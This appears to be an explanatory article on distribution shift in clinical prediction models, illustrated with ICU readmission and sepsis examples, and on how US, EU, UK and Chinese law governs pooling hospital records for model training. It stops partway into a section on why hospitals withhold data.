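# Distribution shift in clinical AI, and why hospital data are hard to pool

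## What is distribution shift, and how is a clinical model's reliability measured?

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, is a difference between the data a statistical model was trained on and the data it is applied to. It can affect any machine-learning system, and it matters in medicine because hospitals now use such models to estimate risks like sepsis, readmission or death from the electronic health record, the digital record of a patient's care. When patients or records differ from those in the training data, a model may rank patients by risk less accurately or estimate risks that are too high or too low, while its output looks the same as before.

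Pacmed Critical, a commercial tool for Dutch intensive care units, performed worse when researchers tested it at a second hospital, though the two hospitals were rather similar. The tool estimates the probability that a patient will return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it, and doctors consult it when deciding whether someone is ready for an ordinary ward. Its developers trained it on records from Amsterdam University Medical Center, where it scored 0.78 on the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) ran the unchanged model on patients from Leiden University Medical Center, and it scored 0.72. After they retrained it on Leiden's records, it scored 0.79.

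The two groups of patients looked similar. Average age was 63 in Amsterdam and 62 in Leiden, average body mass index was 26.4 in both, and death or readmission followed 4.9% of discharges in Amsterdam and 5.7% in Leiden. But the hospitals used record software from different vendors and differed in how often they took some measurements. Planned surgery also accounted for 47% of intensive care admissions in Leiden and 36% in Amsterdam, according to a national registry. De Hond and colleagues suspect that differences in the recorded data and in the setting of care caused the drop, though they did not test this. The confidence intervals around 0.78 and 0.72 just overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Retraining improved performance, however, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

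A model of this kind learns from past patients, each of whom supplies a set of inputs, written x (age, blood pressure, laboratory results), and an outcome, written y, which is 1 if the patient died or was readmitted and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Pacmed Critical uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. This procedure does not distinguish physiology from local custom. If doctors at one hospital order a certain test mainly for patients who already worry them, the fact that a patient had the test predicts a bad outcome there, and the algorithm will use it. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

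Developers hold some patients back to check that a model has not just memorised its training cases. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025), a study of versions of Pacmed Critical at three Dutch hospitals, trained on 80% of each hospital's patients, tested on the other 20%, and kept all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split. Such a test catches memorisation but not dependence on local custom, because the held-out patients lay in the same wards, under the same monitors, and the same staff coded their diagnoses. The test assumes that training patients and future patients come from the same distribution, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) points out that real-world practice does not satisfy this assumption.

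### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome: how common feverish 70-year-olds with sepsis are, how common feverish 70-year-olds without it are, and so on. Distribution shift means that

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y)

where P_deploy describes the deployment population, the patients on whom a hospital actually uses the model. This is a wide definition. Any two hospitals differ in something, so some shift is nearly always present, and a good deal of it does no harm. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, note that it may be unclear beforehand which variations a given model will be sensitive to.

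Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The left-hand split combines what patients look like, P(x), with how likely the outcome is for a patient who looks like that, P(y | x). The right-hand split combines how common the outcome is, P(y), with what patients with and without it look like, P(x | y). Each named kind of shift is a change in one factor while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

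In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, when the same diagnostic logic holds for both. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would still predict risk correctly. Real models only approximate it, and they do so least accurately for the kinds of patients who were rare in the training data, so the younger patients' predicted risks are extrapolated from older patients.

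In prevalence shift P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Seasonal influenza is the example that Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use: on this assumption people with flu have the same symptoms in every season, and there are just more of them in winter. This sounds harmless, but it changes the risk that goes with any given set of symptoms. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how:

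P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

Prevalence shift changes only the second bracket. Suppose, as Guan and colleagues do, that 10% of patients have sepsis at the training hospital and 20% at the new one. The odds in the second bracket then rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. A patient whose risk the model correctly estimates at 30% in the first hospital would have a true risk of about 49% in the second, but the model would still output 30%. Every patient's odds rise by the same factor, so the ranking of patients by risk does not change.

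Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. In 2016, for example, specialists replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on organ dysfunction, called Sepsis-3. A patient with the same measurements might count as septic under one definition but not the other, so a model trained on the older labels predicts sepsis by a definition that doctors no longer use.

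These kinds of shift overlap. As the sepsis arithmetic shows, a change in prevalence also alters P(y | x), and Dolin and colleagues list changing prevalence among the causes of concept shift. The difference between a change in prevalence and concept shift is whether patients with the disease still look the way they did. P(x | y) can also change while P(y) stays the same, as when a new scanner renders the same tumour differently. Butler and colleagues count this as a fourth kind of shift, but it generally changes P(y | x), so in the three-way scheme it falls under concept shift.

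Shifts in only one component are probably rare. Butler and colleagues describe shifts in several components at once as "more common than not in healthcare", and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* presents the same view as a conjecture. Neither work supports this with a count. It is still plausible, because a single event such as a hospital merger or an epidemic tends to change who comes in, how staff examine them and what their symptoms mean.

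### Where shifts come from

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) described the problem to clinicians in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their main example was a sepsis alert used at the University of Michigan Hospital and made by Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records. The hospital had to switch the alert off in April 2020 because Covid-19 was causing false alarms. The letter attributes these to changes in patients' demographics and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the case involves both covariate shift and concept shift.

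The letter sorts causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour, and for each it lists warning signs that clinicians or a hospital committee might notice. Some of the causes are easy to overlook. A more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a detectable level means. If insurers pay more for sepsis than for other diagnoses, doctors document more sepsis. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms come in for testing. The letter is a practical checklist and doesn't estimate how often each cause occurs.

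Butler and colleagues classify shifts by where the change enters the data. At the population level, the patients differ in age, ethnicity, deprivation, disease severity or other illnesses. A model built on hospital admissions may misestimate risk in general practice, where patients are usually at an earlier stage of disease and no doctor has yet selected them for referral.

Their next level concerns how institutions treat, select and record patients. One clinic measures patients' height and weight, while another asks patients to report them. Two doctors can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a subjective rating of consciousness, and a software update can alter medical images. A dataset also contains only patients who reached care and whose records the researchers could obtain, so consent rules further limit who is included.

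The remaining level is change in what the data mean. One example is the new sepsis definition. Another is the move from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the code system for diagnoses, to the tenth, which increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to about 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) examined records of more than 40,000 patients from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the change of edition, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to soften its effect. Their models for predicting death in hospital also performed worse when applied across the change of edition.

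It is useful to trace the cause of a shift because different causes can produce the same statistical pattern but need different repairs. In an invented example from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there. They try importance weighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's. It barely helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient. The right repair is to calibrate the measurements. The framework is a way of thinking through such problems, and Butler and colleagues warn that its categories overlap. They illustrate it with case studies but do not show that models built with it are more robust to shift.

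### Ranking and calibration

A clinical model usually outputs a probability, and a hospital turns this into an alarm by choosing a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk reaches the threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whose predicted risk stays below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

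The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at each threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. The AUROC therefore depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

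Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs, picks up this sort of failure. Among patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 40%, about 40% go on to have the outcome. Analysts commonly summarise it by fitting a small regression of the real outcomes on the predictions, in the form that *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* sets out:

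logit P(y=1) = α + β · logit(p̂), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

Here p̂ is the model's predicted risk, α is the calibration intercept and β is the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. When the slope is 1, a positive intercept means the model underestimates risk overall, and a negative intercept means it overestimates risk. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For instance, if α = 0 and β = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%.

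For example, *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage* describes a scoring chart for the risk of needing a chest drain after a lung biopsy. At a second institution, the unchanged chart had a calibration intercept of 0.41. On its own, that intercept multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which would raise the average predicted risk from 5.9% to roughly 8.6%, close to the observed rate of 8.5%. Only 34 patients there needed a drain, so these figures are rough.

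A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated for the same patients. Dam and colleagues took a model trained at OLVG, a large teaching hospital, and applied it to people leaving intensive care after heart surgery at Amsterdam University Medical Center. It ranked them almost as well as Amsterdam's own model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773, a difference well within random variation. But it predicted an average risk of 8.5%, and only 2.2% of them died or were readmitted. For all other patients, it predicted 11.3% and the actual rate was 9.2%, so an average over all patients would have hidden how much it overestimated risk after heart surgery.

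These errors matter because choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. Doctors often use a 10% threshold with ADNEX, which, as Van Calster and colleagues explain, means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. If a model's estimates are twice the true risk, an estimate of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 5%, and a surgeon using the same threshold accepts up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

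### Why the same model can raise more false alarms elsewhere

Positive predictive value is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and for the nurse or doctor who answers the alarms it may be the figure that matters most. It depends on how common the disease is. Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity and apply it to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

| Share with the disease | Patients with it | Correct alarms | Patients without it | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
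|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 800 | 80 | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| 2% | 20 | 16 | 980 | 98 | 16 / 114 = 14% |

In general, with π for the share of patients who have the disease,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The AUROC is the same at both hospitals because it is calculated entirely from sensitivities and specificities. Sensitivity is measured only in patients with the disease and specificity only in those without it, so both depend on P(x | y), which prevalence shift does not change. If a developer reports only the AUROC, a hospital therefore cannot tell how many of its alarms will be false.

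Real hospitals differ in more than prevalence, and AUROC and the share of alarms that are correct can rank two hospitals in opposite orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own past patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUROC was 0.92 and 20% of alarms were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUROC was 0.85 but 26% of alarms were correct. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the MetroHealth encounters in the analysis and 6.4% of the Oregon ones. If Oregon had matched MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity at its own sepsis rate, the formula shows that about half of its alarms would have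 been correct, rather than 26%.

The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases, on a scale of 0 to 100, also varied, from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or get more alarms than its staff could handle.

### Internal, temporal and external validation

All these measures depend on the patients as well as the model, so it matters where the patients came from. Internal validation tests the model on patients from the same population as the training data. Analysts can hold out a single test set, use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion through the data, or use bootstrapping, which draws repeated random samples from the data. These methods estimate how well the model would perform on other patients from that population.

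Temporal validation tests a model on later data from the institution where it was trained. De Hond and colleagues trained a model on Leiden admissions from 2011 to 2015 and tested it on admissions from 2018 and 2019, where it scored 0.79. Adding the 2016 and 2017 admissions to the training data left the score at 0.79, so the gap of a few years had not measurably lowered it. They left out 2020 because Covid-19 changed both the patients and their care that year.

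External validation tests the model on patients from an institution that supplied none of its training data. But Van Calster and colleagues also count testing on a different time period as external, so a paper that reports "external validation" may have tested the model only on later patients from the same hospital. Many models are never tested at another hospital. Of the 29 studies of delirium models in the review *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, nine reported internal validation only and two temporal validation only, while 14 included an external test. A single external test covers only one place, and results can vary widely. Epic's original sepsis model scored anywhere from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in the external validations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction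 Model of Sepsis* cites.

Even a proper external test is easy to misread, because a fall in AUROC between two hospitals combines the model's loss of performance with the difficulty of ranking the new patients. Separating the two takes a second model trained on local records. In the study by Dam and colleagues, the model from OLVG had an AUROC of 0.740 on its own hospital's patients and 0.705 at both Maasstad Ziekenhuis in Rotterdam and Amsterdam University Medical Center. Maasstad's own model reached only 0.709 on Maasstad's patients, so the OLVG model did almost as well there as the local one. Amsterdam's own model reached 0.765 on Amsterdam's patients, 0.06 higher than the OLVG model.

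## What do privacy and consent laws allow hospitals to share?

Suppose ten hospitals want to pool their intensive care records to train a model that predicts death or readmission, as Pacmed Critical does. The developer asks for several years of dated laboratory results, diagnosis codes, doctors' notes and scans. This is secondary use, the use of health records for something other than the patient's own care. American, European, British and Chinese law all allow it under some conditions. The outright prohibitions are fairly narrow and mainly cover releasing identifiable records without a recognised legal ground, trying to work out who the patients are, and certain transfers abroad. More of the difficulty comes from approvals that take months and from standards vague enough that the hospitals' lawyers can interpret them differently.

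### United States: five routes under HIPAA

In the United States the proposal falls under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. A hospital may use its own records to improve its own care without asking patients, and a contractor may combine several hospitals' records to help each of them do so. Developing a model for general use will usually count as research, and for research the rule offers these routes:

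| Route | What the hospital needs | What it must take out |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A signed form from each patient | Nothing |
| Waiver | Approval from a review board | Anything the project does not need |
| Limited data set | A data use agreement with the recipient | 16 direct identifiers; dates, towns and ZIP codes can stay |
| De-identification by list ("safe harbor") | No approval or agreement | 18 categories of identifier |
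| De-identification by expert | A documented expert opinion | Whatever the expert thinks necessary |

All of these allow a hospital to share, and none obliges it to, so a hospital can still refuse for reasons of its own.

If patients authorise it, hospitals can share complete records, but someone has to find every patient and obtain a signature. This is especially awkward here because death is one of the outcomes the model has to predict. A legal representative can sign for a patient who has died. The rule has a simpler procedure for research on the dead alone, but that procedure does not cover datasets that also include survivors. Patients who sign may also differ from those who don't, a problem known as consent bias.

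An institutional review board, the committee that oversees research ethics at an American institution, can waive the requirement for patients' signatures and let the hospitals release identifiable records. The risk to privacy must be minimal, the researchers must be unable to practicably do the work otherwise, and they must have a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as they can. Studies of thousands of past patients often meet these conditions. One board's waiver can legally cover all ten hospitals, but a hospital may insist on its own board's review. Each hospital must also keep track of the disclosure so that it can tell patients who ask where their records went.

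Hospitals may charge a commercial developer only what it costs to prepare and send identifiable research data, including a limited data set. They need each patient's authorisation to make a profit.

The limited data set is probably the best fit for this model. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but keeps dates of birth, admission and death. The recipient signs an agreement that specifies who may use the data and for what purposes, and promises not to identify or contact the patients. The rule sets no standard wording or deadline for these agreements, so a project may have to negotiate separately with each hospital.

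The Privacy Rule does not cover de-identified data. A hospital may sell or publish them without making the recipient sign a data use agreement, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, explains both methods of de-identification in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012).

The list method is the simpler one to check. A hospital deletes names, contact details, every kind of account or record number, fingerprints, full-face photographs and so on. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Several of the deletions remove information that a modeller would want:

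- **Dates.** Only the year of an admission may stay. The season disappears, and so does the month in which a hospital changed its laboratory test or record software, which makes the resulting shift harder to find.
- **Places.** Nothing smaller than a state may stay, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Researchers often measure deprivation by neighbourhood, so they lose that too.
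- **Great age.** All patients aged 90 or over go into one group.

De-identified records can keep the time between events. MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital, shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount and gives the true period only as a three-year window. A researcher can see that a patient came back after five days, but not that the visit was in March.

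Hospitals that pool data also have to link the records of patients who move between them. A patient may leave intensive care at one of the ten hospitals and die at another. The hospitals need a shared code to join the two records, and under the list method they cannot derive it from personal details such as a Social Security number, even in scrambled form. Without the link, the patient appears in the first hospital's data to have gone home and never returned, and the model trains on the wrong outcome.

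The expert method is more flexible. A person with suitable statistical knowledge certifies that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small". The expert might allow exact dates if the hospital makes other details less precise, or approve a shared code for linking records. Such choices matter because, according to HHS, date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. HHS sets no number for "very small", so two careful experts could reach different conclusions about the same records. Some experts also put an expiry date on their certificates because new outside data can raise the risk later.

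### Notes and scans are harder to clear

Identifiers are harder to remove from doctors' notes than from a table, where a hospital can delete the column headed "name". In a note, the name may appear anywhere, along with a daughter's telephone number or the remark that the patient used to be mayor. HHS makes no exception for free text, so hospitals must remove recognisable identifiers from notes too. Software can find most of them, but if the ten hospitals together contribute a million notes with five identifiers each, a program that catches 99% will miss 50,000. Checking that many notes manually would be expensive, and leaving them out would lose much of what doctors recorded about how ill the patient seemed.

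A scan's file header usually holds the patient's name and record number, and some machines also print them on the image. Hospitals can strip the header and mask the printed text. Head scans are harder to anonymize because software can reconstruct the face from them. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers and had a commercial program match the photographs to faces reconstructed from their brain scans. The program ranked the correct scan first for 70 of them. The pool was small and the researchers already had photographs of everyone in it, so the result doesn't measure the risk for a real hospital archive. But it makes it hard to say whether head scans count as "comparable images", which the list method bans along with full-face photographs. Programs that blur or remove the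 face reduce the risk but can damage nearby parts of the image.

### European Union: one regulation, many national rules

If the ten hospitals are in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Article 9 bans the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies, so the project needs both a legal basis and an exception. Article 89 adds safeguards for research, such as replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) whenever the research can do without the names.

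Hospitals and companies can usually establish an Article 6 basis. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, released its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* for public consultation. Under the draft, research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first collected the data. A public hospital can often rely on its public-interest task, and a company on its "legitimate interest", even if the research is commercial. The research must be genuinely scientific, and the Board proposes six factors for judging that. A project that meets all six is presumed to be scientific, while those responsible for any other project must justify calling it that.

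Article 9 of the GDPR lets the rules for research on health data differ between countries. It allows such research with the patient's explicit consent, or without it where EU or national law provides for this and includes suitable safeguards. Each member state can also add its own conditions for health and genetic data. The EDPB acknowledges that the GDPR does not fully harmonise the rules for research, and its draft does not cover national laws.

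Privacy and consent laws differ considerably between countries. Ireland's Health Research Regulations of 2018 make explicit consent the normal safeguard. To go without it, researchers generally have to persuade a national committee that the public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent. In Finland, under a 2019 act, the authority Findata can permit researchers to combine records from several institutions without patients' consent. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets a hospital use its own patients' records for research but generally doesn't let it pass them to third parties. To share them, the hospital would need consent or another statute that allows it, and hospital laws vary between the German states.

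The same project can require patients' consent in one member state but not in another. A consortium might ask for consent everywhere, which means writing to former patients, or leave out the countries that require it. The EDPB's draft would make consent more practical by letting patients give "broad consent" to an area of research before anyone has designed the particular study. This would help more with future patients than with existing records.

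The GDPR also requires a hospital that collected data directly from its patients to tell them before using the data for a new purpose. An organisation that received the data from someone else can skip this if informing everyone would take disproportionate effort, but the collecting hospital has no such exception.

### When pseudonymised records count as personal data

The developer in the ten-hospital project would receive records with codes in place of names, while each hospital kept the key linking the codes to patients. All GDPR duties apply to these records if they are personal data in the developer's hands, but almost none apply if they are anonymous there.

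The EU's highest court ruled on pseudonymised data on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and sent some of them in pseudonymised form to the firm Deloitte. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent an outsider from identifying the people concerned. But the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collected the data. The Board could identify the people who had commented, so it had to tell them about the transfer even if the data were not personal data for Deloitte. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines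 personal data and pseudonymisation the same way as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

For the hospitals, the records remain personal data, and patients have a right to know who receives them. The developer may fall outside the GDPR, depending on whether it has means "reasonably likely" to identify someone. Identification is harder to rule out for an intensive care record than for a shareholder's comment, because a rare diagnosis, an exact age and a date of death could be enough to match a patient to a newspaper death notice. Each project therefore has to apply the judgment's test to its own data.

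To make the GDPR clearer, the European Commission proposed in its November 2025 Digital Omnibus package that information should not count as personal for an organisation without reasonable means of identifying the person. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, rejected this. By May 2026 their compromise text had deleted it and two of the Commission's three other main GDPR reforms, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October that the governments' final position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymisation. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation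 prevents others from identifying people. Hospitals would get more guidance, but they would still have to judge and document each case.

The package would also change the rules on research and AI. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* describes how the Commission wants the GDPR to define scientific research for the first time. The Council of the EU's June draft accepts that such research may also serve commercial interests, which would reassure a company that wants to join the project.

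The clause on AI has drawn more attention. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the governments' text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. The June draft was narrower, since it kept the other conditions for relying on a legitimate interest. Either way, the clause would do little for the ten hospitals, because a legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6 and they would still need an exception under Article 9. The Commission did propose a new Article 9 exception for AI, but it was meant for sensitive data that end up in a training set unintentionally, not for the health data that a clinical model needs. Developers would have to try to avoid and remove the unintended data.

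None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until Parliament has a position. In December 2026, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest political group had paused Parliament's work.

### The European Health Data Space

A different EU law will change more for this project. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), in force since March 2025, creates the European Health Data Space, a common system for access to health records. Its rules on secondary use apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to the rest, such as genomic data, from March 2031, according to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*. Until those dates, the national rules govern secondary use.

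Under the regulation, the developer will apply to a health data access body, a public authority in each member state, instead of seeking each hospital's agreement. The application must explain what data the developer wants and why. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices, but uses such as advertising or setting insurance premiums are prohibited. If the body grants a permit, hospitals must provide the data, whereas HIPAA permits sharing but lets the hospital decide. The regulation also limits national differences, because member states will generally no longer be able to require patients' consent for access through this system, although they can keep stricter rules for genetic data and a few other kinds.

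The process is still slow and can take about eight months, or longer if deadlines are extended, which the regulation allows. The access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the hospitals have up to three months to supply the data, and the access body then has two months to make the data available. If the ten hospitals are in several countries, the developer can submit one application, but each country's access body decides on access to that country's data. The access bodies may recognise each other's permits but don't have to.

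The developer works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which users can take out only anonymous results. It never receives a copy of the records. The data in the environment are also anonymised by default, and a developer that wants pseudonymised data has to show why it needs them. The regulation forbids any attempt to identify patients.

What the developer wants to take out is the trained model, and whether a model counts as anonymous is an open question. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and in an opinion of December 2024 the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous in every case. Someone would have to test whether an attacker could extract patients' details from it. The access bodies have no settled practice on this yet, and for this project it may turn out to be the hardest legal question in the whole system.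 (The EU AI Act regulates the finished model separately.)

Patients can object to the sharing of their records. They need not give a reason and can change their minds, and a leaflet from Portugal's health IT agency, SPMS (2025), describes the opt-out as simple and intuitive. An objection excludes a patient's records from permits granted later, but not from projects that already have a permit. Member states may also pass laws that override objections for certain important public purposes, but a commercial developer could not normally use these overrides.

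### United Kingdom: confidentiality as well as data protection

Ten English hospitals pooling patient data would have to satisfy two bodies of law, and complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other. British data protection law, which still resembles the GDPR, allows public-interest research on health data without consent, subject to safeguards. Doctors and hospitals also owe patients a common-law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed over many cases.

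Confidentiality law treats patients as having implicitly agreed to the sharing of their records for their own care, but not for building software. In 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for kidney injury. The trust had argued that the transfer was for direct care.

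The hospitals could ask every patient for consent, or they could apply for section 251 support, named after a section of the National Health Service Act 2006, which sets aside the duty of confidentiality for a particular project. The Health Research Authority decides on research applications after advice from its Confidentiality Advisory Group, which considers whether the project is in the public interest, whether asking patients would be practicable and whether anonymised data would be enough. Support comes with conditions and a yearly review. It covers England and Wales. Scotland has its own approval panel, and Northern Ireland has no working equivalent.

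Hospitals can share anonymised data without patients' consent, since the Court of Appeal held in the *Source Informatics* case in 1999 that passing on anonymised prescription data did not breach patients' confidence. If the hospital's care staff remove the identifiers, no outsider sees confidential information, but the project needs consent or section 251 support before the developer's engineers can do it.

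The national data opt-out, which began in 2018, lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. It applies mainly where a project relies on section 251. For such a project, hospitals would check their patient lists against the opt-out register and remove everyone who has objected. The opt-out does not apply to properly anonymised data or to a study the patient has expressly agreed to join. The same project could therefore include different patients depending only on whether identifiers were removed before or after the records left the hospital.

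### Sending records across borders

If the ten hospitals are in different countries, rules on international transfers may also apply. Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the European Economic Area freely only for places whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. The UK is one of them, and in December 2025 the Commission extended that status to December 2031. For the United States, the decision covers only organisations that join the Data Privacy Framework. Most non-profit hospitals and universities cannot join, because the scheme is limited to organisations that the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation regulates.

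Hospitals that cannot send data to an American partner under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework can use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses instead, after assessing whether American surveillance law would undermine them. This mostly takes time and legal work, but for some partners it has been a barrier. *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research*, a 2021 report by the European academies' federations ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, reports that US federal institutions such as the National Institutes of Health could not accept the clauses because they conflict with American law. The framework may not last. The EU's highest court struck down its two predecessors, and although the General Court upheld it in September 2025, the French politician who brought the case has appealed. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed no changes to the GDPR's chapter on transfers,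 as the Council of the EU notes. The EDPB (2026) has approved a certification seal as a further tool for transfers.

The United States restricts exports too. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits access to bulk sensitive data by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by people and companies with close ties to them. "Bulk" means health data on more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months, or genomic data on more than 100. The rule bans selling or licensing such data to these countries, and allows contracts with their suppliers, such as cloud companies, only if they meet security requirements.

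The rule also covers de-identified and encrypted data, so an American hospital can be barred from selling a Chinese developer a dataset that HIPAA allows it to publish. If the buyer is in Germany, the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling the data to a country of concern. Research under a federal grant and many clinical trials for drug approval are exempt, so an academic project may be lawful when a commercial project using the same records is not.

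China also restricts exports of health data. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats health data as sensitive and has no general exception for research. A hospital that relies on consent must get a separate consent from the patient before sending data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, an ordinary institution needs a standard contract or a certificate to export sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people in a year, and a security assessment by the national internet regulator for 10,000 or more. A Chinese hospital in the consortium would quickly reach that threshold if it contributed several years of admissions at once.

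China has separate, stricter rules for genetic material. Foreign organisations may not collect it in China or take it out of the country themselves, and must work through a Chinese partner with official approval or a filing. Rules from 2023 exclude clinical and imaging data from the definition of genetic resource information, so the stricter rules cover a patient's genome but not laboratory results or scans, which fall under the ordinary export rules.

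## Why do hospitals withhold data that the law would let them share?

Even if the ten hospitals find a legal way to pool their intensive care records, each one still has to approve the project, sign a contract, check the developer's security and prepare the data. American hospitals and, for now, most European ones can refuse at any of these steps. Refusing is often safer, because a hospital takes much of the blame if something goes wrong but gets only a small part of the benefit if the model works.

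### From approval to a usable dataset

Ethics review usually comes first, and committees often ask for changes, which may differ from one committee to another. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes seeking approval at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took between 52 and 798 days per clinic, with a median of 286, and the team spent about 4,680 hours on the process. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly to change the wording of the consent form.

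Those figures are old, and approval may be easier for studies that only use existing records. Since 2020, US rules have also required most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single review board, although privately funded developers don't have to.

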